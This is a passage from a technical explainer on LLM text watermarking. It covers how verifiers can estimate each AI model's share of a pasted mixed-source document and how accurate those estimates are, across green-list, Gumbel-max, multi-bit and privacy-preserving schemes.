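Even the combined share of A and B is uncertain if their watermarks differ in strength. Suppose B picks green tokens only 65 percent of the time, so the rate under the shared key is 64.5 percent. C's separate key still gives C a share of 10 percent. But A could have written 58 percent of the document and B nothing, or A 10 percent and B 80 percent, or anything in between, so their combined share could be anywhere from 58 to 90 percent. Gumbel-max scores might do better, because they take many values and their distribution contains more information than their average.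 A verifier who knew the exact distribution of each model's scores could use the differences in shape. Green-list scores are only 0 or 1, so their average contains all their information except their order in the text.

Models that share a key may still be separable if they use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, had three small open models take turns writing a text, all with the same key but each with its own tokenizer. Scoring the whole text with one model's tokenizer revealed a green-list signal only in the part that model had written. In separate tests on single-model texts, with the false-positive rate at 1 percent, a green-list detector caught 99.6 percent of marked texts with the right tokenizer and less than 2 percent with the wrong one. One key used with three tokenizers therefore seems to provide three tracers.

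Wang and Li regard this dependence on the tokenizer as a defect, since a reader usually doesn't know which model might have written a text. Their scheme, ByteMark, works with bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, which are the same whichever model produced the text. The software hashes the shared key with up to eight preceding bytes to give every possible next byte a number between 0 and 1. It averages these numbers over the bytes of each candidate token and makes the quarter of tokens with the highest averages more likely. A detector can then average the numbers over the whole text without a tokenizer. It detected 99.5 percent of marked texts, and in the relay among three models the signal continued through both changes of model.

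ByteMark thus provides one tracer for all participating models. It can separate their text from everything else, so it can show that AI contributed to a document, but not which model did. Wang and Li tested detection but did not test estimating shares. Estimating the total AI share from the average would also require the models to mark their text about equally strongly, for the same reason as with A and B.

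A common signal could still be useful alongside separate keys if the verifier lacks the key for one of the models. Suppose that A, B and C carry the common signal as well as their own watermarks, and that the 120 unexplained tokens came from a fourth model, D, which also carries the common signal but whose own key the verifier doesn't have. The verifier would use the common signal to measure a total AI share of 92 percent, then subtract the 80 percent from A, B and C, leaving 12 percent for D. The other 8 percent would be the person's. If A, B and C were the only models, the common signal would add nothing to what their keys already show. This method assumes that a model can carry two watermarks at once without weakening either. Wang and Li also acknowledge that losing the shared key would expose every participating model's watermark.

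### Watermarks that carry a message

Models could also share one key but mark their text with different messages. A multi-bit watermark carries a string of zeros and ones that a detector can read back. *ArcMark* (2026) lists the model's identity and the user's identity as examples of what the string could encode. Two bits are enough to label four models as 00, 01, 10 and 11.

Most multi-bit schemes use position allocation, which *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) introduced. As *BiMark* (2025) describes it, the software hashes the preceding tokens to choose one bit of the message and to split the vocabulary into two halves. It favours one half if that bit is 1 and the other if it is 0. The detector repeats the hashing, counts how many tokens for each bit came from each half, and infers the bit's value from the half with more tokens.

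If each model picks from the favoured half 75 percent of the time, the detector reads a 1 in 75 percent of tokens when the bit is 1, in 25 percent when it is 0, and in 50 percent when the text is unmarked. The two bit averages for models 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then (25, 25), (25, 75), (75, 25) and (75, 75). An equal mix of 00 and 11 averages (50, 50), but so do an equal mix of 01 and 10 and a document with no watermark.

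Two bits are enough to label four models, but their averages provide two tracers, which can separate at most three sources. They can separate models 00 and 01 and unmarked text, but not models 00 and 11 and unmarked text, because unmarked text has the same signature as an equal mix of 00 and 11. Similarly, a 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values, but its bit averages can separate at most 17 sources.

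Reading the message by majority vote can attribute a document to a model that wrote none of it. If models 011, 101 and 110 each write a third of a document, each bit is 1 in two thirds of the text, so the detector would read the message as 111.

The limit depends on how a scheme encodes its bits. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) puts the whole message into every token. For two bits, the software splits the vocabulary in half twice, independently, and favours tokens according to how many splits put them on the side that matches the message. Each token therefore provides a reading of both bits. The decoder takes a majority vote on each bit separately, so a mix of 00 and 11 would look the same as a mix of 01 and 10.

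But a verifier could also count how often a token's two readings agree. If each reading is correct 75 percent of the time, independently of the other, they agree in 62.5 percent of tokens from models 00 and 11, 37.5 percent from models 01 and 10, and 50 percent of unmarked tokens. The rate of agreement is a third tracer, which is enough to separate all four models if there is no unmarked text. These figures are calculated from the basic version of the scheme. They would change under another version from Gloaguen and colleagues, which favours whichever bits are lagging.

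An older method, Cycle-Shift, treats each message as a separate key. Two bits then provide four scores, one for each model, and the verifier can use the same equations as for separate keys. But each extra bit doubles the number of scores to compute.

| Two-bit design | Tracers available | Most sources it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in each token | 2 | 3 |
| Both bits in each token, counting pairs of readings | 3 | 4 |
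| A separate key for each message | 4 | 5 |

Another family of schemes gives each bit its own segment of the text. According to *HiMark* (2026), their detectors can have trouble aligning the segments after someone removes large portions, so these schemes seem a poor fit for pasted documents.

Some detectors that test every message separately already compute the scores a verifier would need, but report only the best match. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CredID*, propose that a trusted third party give each AI company a secret identifier. To trace a text, the third party and the companies test it against all the candidate identifiers and choose the best match. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SAEMARK*, also test each candidate key and return the strongest match. Such a detector would attribute the 1,000-token document to model A and discard the scores for B and C. In CredID, keeping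 all the scores might be enough to estimate the shares.

### When only a few sources are present

The limit of one more source than tracers applies when any of the candidates might be present. A verifier may have reason to think only a few are, since a person who uses AI for a document probably doesn't use a dozen models. That can rule out many mixtures that would otherwise fit. In the four-food example, knowing that the animal ate at most three of the foods would leave only two possible diets, one without D and one without B.

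More generally, if at most t sources are present, two competing explanations of the same mixture involve at most 2t sources between them. By the uniqueness condition, only one explanation can be right if the tracers can separate any 2t of the candidates. This requires at least 2t − 1 tracers, a minimum that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. With at most two sources present, three tracers could be enough for a hundred candidates if no four of the candidates' signatures lie in the same plane.

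Bit averages allow less freedom, because the models' signatures have to sit at the corners of a square, a cube or its equivalent in more dimensions. With two bits, at most two models present and no unmarked text, the only ambiguous document is one whose averages are both exactly 50 percent. For example, a mix of 70 percent 00 and 30 percent 11 averages 30 percent on each bit, which no other pair can produce.

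A third bit can remove the remaining ambiguity. In *Signature codes for weighted binary adder channel and multimedia fingerprinting*, Fan, Gu and colleagues (2019) studied the same equations to catch people who blend their individually marked copies of a film or image before leaking it. Each person has a code of zeros and ones, and the blend contains a weighted average of the codes, with unknown weights that add up to one. Fan and colleagues looked for sets of codes in which no two groups of up to t people can produce the same average.

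One of their examples has three bits and five codes: 000, 001, 011, 101 and 110. Three tracers can't separate five sources in general, but they can here if the text comes from at most two of the five. Suppose the three bits average 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 after correction for watermark strength. The only pair that fits is 70 percent 001 and 30 percent 110. Without the limit to two sources, a mix of 30 percent 000, 10 percent 001, 30 percent 011 and 30 percent 101 would also fit.

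If these were text watermarks with one bit in each token, unmarked text and an equal mix of 001 and 110 would both average 0.5 on every bit, so the verifier couldn't tell them apart. Dropping 110 would solve this. The verifier could then identify any one or two of five sources: the four remaining models and unmarked text.

The gain grows quickly with longer messages. Fan and colleagues cite a proof by Egorova and colleagues that n bits can support at least 2^(n/t) candidates, with n/t rounded down, if no more than t are present. Twenty bits are therefore enough for 1,024 candidates if each document has at most two contributors, compared with 21 candidates if any mixture is possible. The simplest way to find the right pair is to try all of the about 524,000 possible pairs.

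Knowing that few sources are present doesn't help distinguish two sources with identical signatures. For example, a verifier who is certain that only one of two unmarked sources contributed still can't tell which. Fan and colleagues also prove that no set of codes can guarantee to identify every contributor if the averages contain any error, because a contributor's share can be so small that removing it changes the averages by less than that error. This limit matters more for identifying every contributor than for measuring the main shares.

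### Tracing users who pool their text

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) also aims to identify contributors. In one of its examples, three ChatGPT users write a legal brief together, each combining text from their own conversations with some they wrote themselves. Giving each user a separate key would make it possible to trace them, but checking a text would mean testing every key, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time.

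Cohen and colleagues instead give each user a code of L bits and use 2L keys, one for each value of each bit. For each block of text it generates, the software picks a random bit of the user's code and marks the block with the key for that bit and its value. To trace a text, the verifier tests it for all 2L keys, records which value it detects for each bit, and compares the result with the users' codes.

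If several users contributed, the verifier may find a mixture of their codes. Cohen and colleagues therefore choose the codes so that, up to a set number of contributors, the verifier can identify at least one of them without accusing anyone innocent, except with negligible probability. The number of marked blocks needed grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of contributors. The scheme can't guarantee that more than one contributor will be identified, because the group might publish one member's text unchanged.

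The verifier sometimes finds both values at the same position, which shows that users with different codes contributed. The basic scheme records only one. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording both, which might reveal more of the contributors. Either way, the result identifies contributors but doesn't measure their shares, because the test for each key has only two outcomes. A user who wrote most of the brief would look the same as one who wrote just enough to trigger detection.

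A version that kept average scores could recover some information about the shares, assuming equal watermark strengths. Each key's score would measure the combined share of all users with that key's value at its position. The two combined shares at any position add up to the total marked share, which is the same at every position, so the 2L keys provide only L + 1 independent tracers. With two positions, four keys provide three tracers. These would distinguish unmarked text from an equal mix of users 00 and 11, but they still couldn't distinguish that mix from an equal mix of 01 and 10.

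## Can shares be found when watermark strength is unknown?

The verifier calculates a model's share by dividing the excess under that model's key by the strength of its watermark. But the strength depends on how predictable each token was when the model chose it, which depends on the prompt, any hidden instructions and the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely when it is low. The verifier usually has only the finished text. Running the model on that text wouldn't make up for the missing prompt, because a sentence that looks hard to predict may have been almost certain if the user had asked the model to repeat it.

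In the 1,000-token example, models A, B and C wrote 40, 30 and 10 percent of the document, and the verifier assumed that each picks green tokens 75 percent of the time under its own key. Suppose B's passage was more predictable, so that B picked green tokens only 65 percent of the time. Its 300 tokens then contain 195 green ones instead of 225, and the document's green rate under B's key is 54.5 percent instead of 57.5. The verifier divides the 4.5-point excess over 50 percent by the assumed 25 and gets 18 percent for B instead of 30. The estimates for A and C don't change, so the estimate for unmarked text rises from 20 to 32 percent.

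More text would not correct the error from assuming the wrong watermark strength, because the estimate settles at the true share multiplied by the true strength and divided by the assumed strength. Ecologists have a similar problem with foods of unequal concentration, but they can measure the concentrations.

The verifier can still set limits on each share. With half the vocabulary green and a δ of 2, a model picks green tokens at most 88 percent of the time on average, however freely it can choose among tokens, so the watermark's strength is at most 38 points. Excesses of 10, 4.5 and 2.5 points therefore mean A wrote at least 26 percent of the document, B at least 12 and C at least 7. B's share could be anything from 12 to 67 percent, a range too wide to be very useful.

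### Why green-list scores are not enough

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues asks whether the scores themselves can make up for the unknown strength. It describes the scores under one model's key as a mixture of two distributions:

F(x) = (1 − s)F₀(x) + sF₁(x)

where s is the model's share, F(x) is the fraction of the text's scores that are at most x, and F₀ and F₁ are the corresponding fractions for unmarked and marked tokens. The verifier knows F₀ and can estimate F from the text, but doesn't know s or F₁.

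The study assumes that every position has the same chance of being marked, which isn't true of passages pasted end to end. But its estimators don't depend on the order of the scores, so they should work for pasted passages too.

Green-list scores are only 0 or 1, so the mixture reduces to a single number, the green rate:

green rate = γ + s(μ − γ)

where γ is the green rate in unmarked text and μ is the rate in marked text. This one equation has two unknowns, s and μ, which is how Li and colleagues prove that the share is not identifiable. In the example, B's green rate of 54.5 percent fits a share of 30 percent with μ at 65 percent, but also a share of 18 percent with μ at 75, or 45 percent with μ at 60.

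When many solutions fit equally well, statisticians often add a small penalty for large values, which selects one of them, much as the prior does in an ecologist's Bayesian model. Li and colleagues show that the selected answer is generally wrong, even with unlimited data. When γ is 30 percent and μ is 90 percent, their formula gives an estimate of 62 percent for a true share of 50 percent and 31 percent for a true share of 10 percent.

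### Counting the lowest scores

With Gumbel-max, the verifier can use more than the average score, and the lowest scores are the most useful. When two tokens are equally likely, the software picks the one with the higher r, so a marked token scores below 0.1 only if both r values are below 0.1. Such a low score occurs once in 100 marked tokens, compared with once in ten unmarked tokens. With ten equally likely tokens, it occurs once in 10 billion marked tokens.

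In general, the density of marked scores at r is the sum of r^(1/p − 1) over the candidate tokens, where p is each token's probability. If every p is below 1, every term falls to zero as r does. Nearly all of the very lowest scores therefore come from unmarked text. Unmarked scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so counting them at the low end shows how many there are altogether:

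s = 1 − F(x)/x, as x approaches zero

The formula doesn't contain the watermark's strength. Suppose that B uses Gumbel-max and always chooses between two equally likely tokens. B wrote 300 of the 1,000 tokens, and the other 700 score as unmarked under its key. The figures below follow from the formula:

| Scores counted | Expected number | Average estimate of B's share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
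| Below 0.10 | 73 | 27.0% | 8 points |
| Below 0.05 | 36 | 28.5% | 12 points |
| Below 0.01 | 7 | 29.7% | 26 points |

A lower threshold brings the average closer to the true 30 percent but leaves fewer scores to count, so the estimate becomes less reliable.

Li and colleagues prove that the share is identifiable for any scheme with continuous scores if three conditions hold. First, as scores get lower, their frequency in marked text relative to unmarked text approaches zero. Second, this relative frequency stays below a fixed limit for all scores. Third, no token is fully predictable. The first two conditions hold for Gumbel-max and for inverse transform, a scheme that chooses each token using one random number and a random ordering of the vocabulary. The third depends on the text.

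### What predictable tokens do to the count

A fully predictable token scores the same as unmarked text, so the low-score count includes it as unmarked. If 30 percent of B's tokens were fully predictable, B's estimated share would settle at 21 percent instead of the true 30 percent.

*Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions* (Chai and Wang, 2026) points out that the usual formula for a model's probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly 1. But some systems discard unlikely tokens before the draw, which can leave only one candidate, with probability 1.

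Nearly certain tokens are almost as bad in practice. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, scores below 0.001 are 92 percent as common in marked text as in unmarked text. Lowering that figure to 50 percent would require a threshold of about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, and no document is long enough to contain a score that low. About 30 percent of the choices in the ChatGPT-3.5-turbo sample described earlier were at least this predictable. For such text, the low-score count would miss more than a quarter of the model's share.

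Chai and Wang calculated how slowly the error shrinks when the verifier has only the document's scores. Normally, four times as much text halves the error. But if a model's most likely token can have a probability of up to 99 percent, the exponents in their proofs imply that halving the worst-case error takes at least 29 times as much text. The guarantee for their estimator requires about 55,000 times as much. Real text may be easier than the worst case, but the verifier can't tell how much easier without knowing how predictable the text was.

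They also asked whether the verifier could do better by using the r values of the tokens that the model didn't choose. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, and each always has a probability of at least 25 percent, the watermark never chooses a token whose r is below the cube of the other's. A quarter of unmarked tokens break this rule, so the verifier can estimate the unmarked share by counting violations, without any bias from unknown strength. But with three tokens, only one-sixteenth of unmarked tokens break the corresponding rule, and with a vocabulary of tens of thousands, practically none do, so the method seems useless for ordinary language models.

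### Borrowing the strength from other text

Marked tokens are hard to pick out, so a verifier cannot easily measure the strength within the document by finding them first. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) study rules that judge each Gumbel-max token by its own score. They prove that, across all the cases they consider, no such rule can reliably separate marked tokens from unmarked ones, even in very long texts. Their method for finding some of the marked tokens uses an estimate of the share as input.

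Li and colleagues propose measuring the strength on reference text instead. The verifier generates fully watermarked text with a comparable open model, scores it, and uses the results in place of the unknown F₁:

s = (F₀(x) − F(x)) / (F₀(x) − F₁(x))

This is the same calculation as dividing an excess by a strength, except that it uses the fraction of low scores instead of the average. The formula corrects for the low scores in marked text, so the verifier can use a higher threshold and count more tokens.

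A further version uses every score, each with the weight:

(1 − g) / ((1 − s) + sg)

where g is how common that score is in marked text relative to unmarked text. The weights depend on the share, which is what the verifier is trying to find, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the share stops changing.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy for verifiers who know F₁ but not which token had which probabilities. In the worst case, no method based on the scores can have an average error below τ/√(2n), where n is the number of tokens and 1/τ² is the average of (1 − g)²/((1 − s) + sg) over unmarked scores. With accurate reference text, the weighted estimator's error is at most about τ/√n, which is 1.4 times the limit. For B's 300 tokens in the Gumbel-max example, τ is about 1.7, so the limit is 3.8 percentage points and the weighted estimator's average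 error should be at most about 5.3 points.

Reference text ought to help with green lists too. Chai and Wang, citing the 2025 study, write that consistent estimation is impossible there even with such side information. This seems too strong, because the study's proof applies only when both the share and the marked green rate are unknown, and reference text with the same average predictability would supply the green rate. In the study's simulation, the estimators that used reference text did fail on green lists, giving shares near 100 percent. But Li and colleagues report that the reference scores in that test were all 1, so they contained no information about the watermark's strength.

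The difficulty is finding reference text as predictable as the marked part of the document. If the reference text is less predictable, the verifier will overestimate the watermark's strength and underestimate the share, as in the example with B.

### How well the estimators worked

Li and colleagues first tested their methods on simulated Gumbel-max text, with a million scores for each estimate. In the low-score count's worst setting, its error averaged 2.1 percentage points, while the weighted estimator's averaged 0.11.

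They then had three open language models each continue 500 documents by 500 tokens. At each step, the software applied the watermark with a set probability and otherwise chose the token normally. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for Gumbel-max on news-like web text. The last column is for an existing method that labels each token as marked or unmarked and counts the labels.

| Model and temperature | Low-score count | Weighted, with reference text | Labelling tokens |
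|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| OPT-13B, 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 26.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.7 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 12.3 |
| OPT-13B, 0.7 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, 0.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Lowering the temperature, which makes the text more predictable, raised the weighted estimator's error at least fivefold for every model. At the lower temperature, the simple count of low scores did slightly better than the weighted estimator with LLaMA3.1-8B. On scientific papers at a temperature of 1, the weighted estimator's errors were between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

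These are best-case figures because the researchers estimated F₁ from the test data itself, pooling all the watermarked scores from their mixtures. The reference text therefore had almost the same predictability as the text under test. A verifier who doesn't know the prompt can't arrange such a match. The researchers acknowledge that the distribution of marked scores can be hard to estimate when the text differs from the reference. The smallest errors also seem to depend on pooling many continuations, since an error of 0.4 points is far below what one would expect from the formula for a single 500-token text.

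The estimates also cover only the tokens that carry a model's watermark. In these tests, the software left a token unmarked if the preceding four tokens had already occurred, and the researchers adjusted the true share to account for this. To find how much a model wrote, a verifier would have to add back these unmarked tokens and any whose signal was lost to editing.

### Does this apply to SynthID-Text?

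The 2025 study doesn't analyse SynthID-Text, the watermark used for Gemini, so its proofs and error figures don't cover it. But judging by the tournament's rules, part of the low-score idea should still apply. A token with a zero in some round can win that round only against another token with a zero, so tokens with zeros in several early rounds should be rare in marked text.

For example, one unmarked token in 32 has zeros in all of the first five rounds. When a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, about one marked token in 212 does. A verifier who counted these tokens and assumed they were all unmarked would estimate a true share of 30 percent as about 25 percent. Counting longer runs of zeros would reduce the bias but leave fewer tokens to count, just as lower thresholds do for Gumbel-max, and some bias would always remain because the number of rounds is finite. The verifier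 would also have to keep each token's row of digits, because the average over all the rounds doesn't show which rounds had zeros.

Some watermarks still produce low scores even in unpredictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe a toy version of Gumbel-max that sometimes chooses tokens without using the key. If it did so for 40 percent of tokens, those tokens would score as unmarked, and counting low scores would find only 60 percent of the model's share. Their main subject, textGrain, is a newer scheme that also leaves some of the choice to chance after the key is fixed. They prove that it is harder to detect than Gumbel-max when little of the watermark survives, but they don't examine whether shares are identifiable under it.

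### Unknown strengths with several keys

The results for one key extend to several, although this is a deduction and no one seems to have published a test of it. Under model A's key, the other models' tokens score as unmarked, so the document's scores are a mixture of A's marked scores and unmarked ones. The verifier can apply the low-score count separately to A's, B's and C's keys. If all three models use Gumbel-max and none of their tokens are fully predictable, all three shares are identifiable and the remainder is unmarked. K keys can therefore still separate K + 1 sources.

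Averages alone can't determine the shares when watermark strengths are unknown. K keys provide K averages, but the verifier has to find K shares and K strengths. Each extra green-list key adds one equation and two unknowns, so more keys don't help.

If the strengths are unknown but equal, the averages still give the models' relative shares. In the original 1,000-token example, the excesses of 10, 7.5 and 2.5 points mean that A, B and C contributed in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1, whatever the common strength. If the verifier also knows that the document contains no unmarked text, that ratio determines each model's share. But the strengths may differ even if all the companies use the same scheme and settings, because one model may have written code and another an essay.

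Counting low scores would also help when two models share a key. With green lists of different strengths, the combined share of A and B in the earlier example could be anywhere from 58 to 90 percent. With Gumbel-max, we could tell from the lowest scores that the combined share is 70 percent, but not how it divides between A and B.

### Estimating shares of a collection

An investigator with thousands of posts may need to know only what fraction of them came from a particular model. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) presents a watermark designed for such collections. Many users object to watermarks that can identify individual texts, so this one puts only a little evidence in each text.

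The software gives one colour to each complete response instead of colouring every token. It hashes the response with the key, which makes about half of all possible responses green and the rest red. The software returns the first response if it is green. If it is red, the software returns it with probability e^(−b) and otherwise generates another, up to a limit of 20 in the tests. Here b is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget reveals less about each text.

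When b is 1, the software keeps a red response 37 percent of the time. About 73 percent of marked texts are therefore green, compared with 50 percent of unmarked ones, so a single green text is weak evidence of a watermark. The method resembles surveys on sensitive subjects in which respondents randomly change some of their answers. Researchers can estimate how many people did something without being sure whether any particular person did.

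To estimate the fraction of marked texts, the verifier subtracts 0.5 from the green rate and divides by 0.231, the difference between the green rates of marked and unmarked texts. If 1,092 of 2,000 texts are green, the estimate is 20 percent. This is the green-list equation applied to texts instead of tokens, with a strength that the designers set in advance. They can do so because a response of 50 tokens can usually take a great many forms, about half of them green, while a single token may have only one plausible choice.

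The strength is still uncertain when a prompt has very few possible responses. If every prompt had only one, the software could never replace a red response with a green one. About half of the marked texts would be green, as in unmarked text, and the estimated fraction would be close to zero. Han and Hashimoto prove that limited variety lowers the green rate of marked texts on average over possible keys, and that more text doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Making more than half of the possible responses green would reduce this bias but also make the estimates noisier.

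The researchers tested the method with four open models on collections of 2,000 short web texts, with 10 to 90 percent of the texts watermarked. With b at 1, the average bias was 0.4 percentage points, and 90 percent of the estimates fell within a band of about 7 points on either side. With b at 3, the band narrowed to about 3 points. A harder test used 100 responses to a single prompt, with b at 2. For essays, the bias was again about 0.4 points, but the typical error was about 11 points. Estimates for computer code were less accurate, especially when few of the texts were watermarked.

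If several companies used this watermark with separate keys, an investigator could estimate how many of a campaign's posts came from each company's model. Under each key, about half of the posts from other sources would be green, so the same equations would apply. But the estimate would count posts rather than tokens, so a one-line reply would count as much as an essay. Each response must also be complete and unedited, since changing one token gives the whole text a new random colour. The method couldn't divide the briefing paper, in which someone had pasted several responses together.

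## How accurate are the shares in a real document?

Even when the verifier knows every watermark's strength, the equations give the right shares only on average. In the 1,000-token example, where A, B and C wrote 40, 30 and 10 percent of the document, the expected number of green tokens under A's key is 600. But each token's colour depends partly on chance, so the actual count might be 585 or 620.

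No one seems to have published the resulting error for several keys, but it follows from the usual formula for the variance of a count. A token that is green with probability q adds q(1 − q) to the variance. A's 400 tokens are each green with probability 75 percent under A's key, so they add 75. The other 600 are green half the time and add 150. The total variance is 225, so the standard deviation is 15 tokens, or 1.5 percent of the document. Dividing by the watermark's strength of 25 points gives A's share a standard error of 6 percentage points. About 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true share.

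The verifier calculates the unmarked share by subtracting the other three from 100%, so their errors all carry over to it. Colours under separate keys are independent, so the variances of the three estimates add up. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for documents of different lengths with the same mixture.

| Tokens | A (40%) | B (30%) | C (10%) | Unmarked (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
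| 500 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 15.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

At 1,000 tokens, the estimate for C would usually fall between −2 and 22 percent, so the verifier couldn't tell whether C had contributed at all. At 10,000 tokens it would usually fall between 6 and 14 percent. For any model, the standard error is roughly:

σ / (d√n)

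where σ is the standard deviation of a single unmarked token's score (0.5 for this green list), d is the watermark's strength and n is the number of tokens. Halving the error takes four times as much text, and so does making up for a watermark half as strong. If B picked green tokens only 65 percent of the time, and the verifier knew it, the standard error of B's share at 1,000 tokens would rise from 6 to about 10 points. Repeated phrases make matters somewhat worse, because they add length without adding independent scores.

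Testing more keys doesn't change the error for any one model, but it makes a high estimate for some absent model more likely. Suppose the verifier tests 32 keys on the 1,000-token document, and 29 of them belong to models that wrote none of it. Each absent model's estimate would vary around zero with a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of the 29 would average about 13 percent, which is more than C's true share. The verifier would have to ignore estimates below about 19 percent to keep the chance of naming any absent model to about 5 percent. At 10,000 tokens, this threshold falls to about 6 percent.

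Replacing negative estimates with zero would make the total much less accurate. Each absent model would then average 2.5 percent instead of zero, and the 29 together would appear to have written 73 percent of the document. It would be better to keep the negative values, or to fit all the shares together, requiring that none is negative and that they add up to one.

### Finding passages under one key

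Unlike a blended tissue sample, a pasted document has its tokens in a particular order, and averaging discards that order. If C's 100 tokens form one passage, about 75 of them are green under C's key. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the excess of 25 tokens is five standard deviations. Measured over the whole document, the same excess is only 1.6 standard deviations. A verifier who knew where the passage was could therefore establish that C had contributed, and measure C's share by counting the passage's tokens.

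A document of 1,000 tokens contains 500,500 possible passages. Testing them all is slow in long documents, and some unmarked passages will look marked by chance. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of tests by cutting the text into blocks of 32 tokens, then 64, 128 and so on. Any passage contains at least one block a quarter of its length, but if the passage is short, that block may be too short to distinguish a watermark from chance. C's passage is certain to contain a complete 32-token block, with about 24 green tokens. But if nothing in the document were marked, there would still be a 10 percent chance that at least one of its 31 such blocks would have that many.

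Zhao and colleagues inserted watermarked passages into human-written documents, so that a tenth of each document was watermarked. For green-list text from LLaMA-7B in news-like web documents, testing each document in blocks detected 91 percent of them, compared with 60 percent for a single test of the whole text. Both methods falsely flagged 3.4 percent of unmarked documents, although the nominal false-alarm rate for each block was 1 in 100,000.

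A second method from the same paper finds the boundaries. It smooths the scores by averaging them over neighbourhoods of several sizes, then labels every position where the smoothed score exceeds a threshold. The researchers measured its accuracy by intersection over union, which is the number of correctly labelled tokens divided by the number in the true passage, the labelled passage or both. The averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across watermarks, models and types of document. With three 300-token passages in a 6,000-token text, the average was 0.80.

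These figures limit the error in a share. If the intersection over union is 0.8, the number of labelled tokens is between 80 and 125 percent of the true number. In the 6,000-token text, where the passages made up 15 percent, counting labels would then give a share between 12 and 19 percent. The error could be much smaller, since tokens missed at one end of a passage can offset tokens wrongly labelled at the other.

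Other methods look for the places where the scores change. *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2024) repeatedly splits the text at likely change points. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) treats each marked passage as an "epidemic", in which the average score rises for a while and then returns to its baseline. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the text's length.

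How well a search works depends on how the marked text is arranged. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Gumbel-max developed at Meta, which switches at random between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. Both keys mark the same model's text, so they don't help to separate models. The detector searches overlapping windows of different lengths and requires stronger evidence as the number of possibilities increases. It also tests the whole text and reports whichever result is most significant after these corrections.

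The researchers inserted 400 marked tokens into unmarked Wikipedia text. When the tokens formed one block, the detector found them even in a document of 12,000 tokens, with a p-value below 1 in 10,000. A test of the whole text failed in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the detector still found the 400 tokens when they were split into three pieces, but not into five pieces of about 80.

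Splitting affects a whole-document average only through the few tokens at the start of each piece, which lose their context. Averaging may therefore work better for measuring a model whose sentences are scattered through a long text, while searching works better for a few substantial passages.

Blanchet and colleagues tested even more scattered signals. They generated 400-token texts with OPT-1.3B and replaced, inserted or deleted 10 to 40 percent of the tokens at random. Their method, SPOT, ignores the order of the scores and labels only tokens with very high scores as watermarked. For each possible threshold, it estimates how many unmarked tokens would exceed it by chance and compares this with the number of tokens that do. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the expected fraction of unmarked tokens among those labelled is acceptably small.

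After random replacements, and with a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent, SPOT found 43 percent of the surviving marks in text generated at a temperature of 1, 20 percent at 0.7 and 12 percent at 0.5. The smoothing method from Zhao and colleagues, which had worked well on unbroken passages, found only 3 percent at a temperature of 1. Blanchet and colleagues' proof that marked tokens can't be reliably separated from unmarked ones doesn't cover methods that use token order. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that such methods might do better when the marks come in longer blocks.

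### Labelling tokens when there are many keys

Zhou and colleagues use that order to decide which of several keys marked each token. Assigning every token to its highest-scoring key produces too many false positives when there are many candidates. With 32 keys, the verifier can bring the false-positive rate back to 5 percent by raising the threshold for a Gumbel-max score from 0.95 to about 0.998. But the right key's score then has to pass this stricter threshold and exceed the other 31 scores. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, a single-key test would detect 18.5 percent of its marked tokens, while the stricter rule with 32 keys would label only 0.6 percent correctly. Real text is easier to label because it contains some improbable tokens whose scores are very close to 1.

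Zhou and colleagues derive the rule that correctly labels as many marked tokens as possible at a given false-positive rate. For each key, the verifier takes the probability that this key was in use at that point, if any was, and multiplies it by how common the observed score is in marked text relative to unmarked text. The verifier picks the key with the largest product and reports it if the product exceeds a threshold.

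Suppose that, judging from the surrounding text, a token has a 90 percent chance of coming from A and a 10 percent chance of coming from B, and that it scores 0.97 under A's key and 0.99 under B's. With four equally likely tokens, those scores are 3.7 and 3.9 times as common in marked text as in unmarked text. Multiplying each ratio by the corresponding chance gives about 3.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the verifier picks A despite its lower score. In effect, the rule sets a lower threshold for likely keys and a higher one for unlikely keys. It also ensures that a marked token gets the wrong key's label at most 5.13 percent of the time when the false-positive rate is 5 percent.

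The verifier doesn't know either number, so the BLADE detector estimates both. It estimates the first from the scores of all the tokens before and after the one it is judging. To do this, it assumes that each token probably has the same source as the one before it, with a small chance of switching to another key or to unmarked text. It estimates the second from a sample of token probabilities from the model that generated the text. Because BLADE leaves out the score of the token it is judging, under the researchers' assumptions, poor estimates make it miss more marks but don't raise its false-positive rate.

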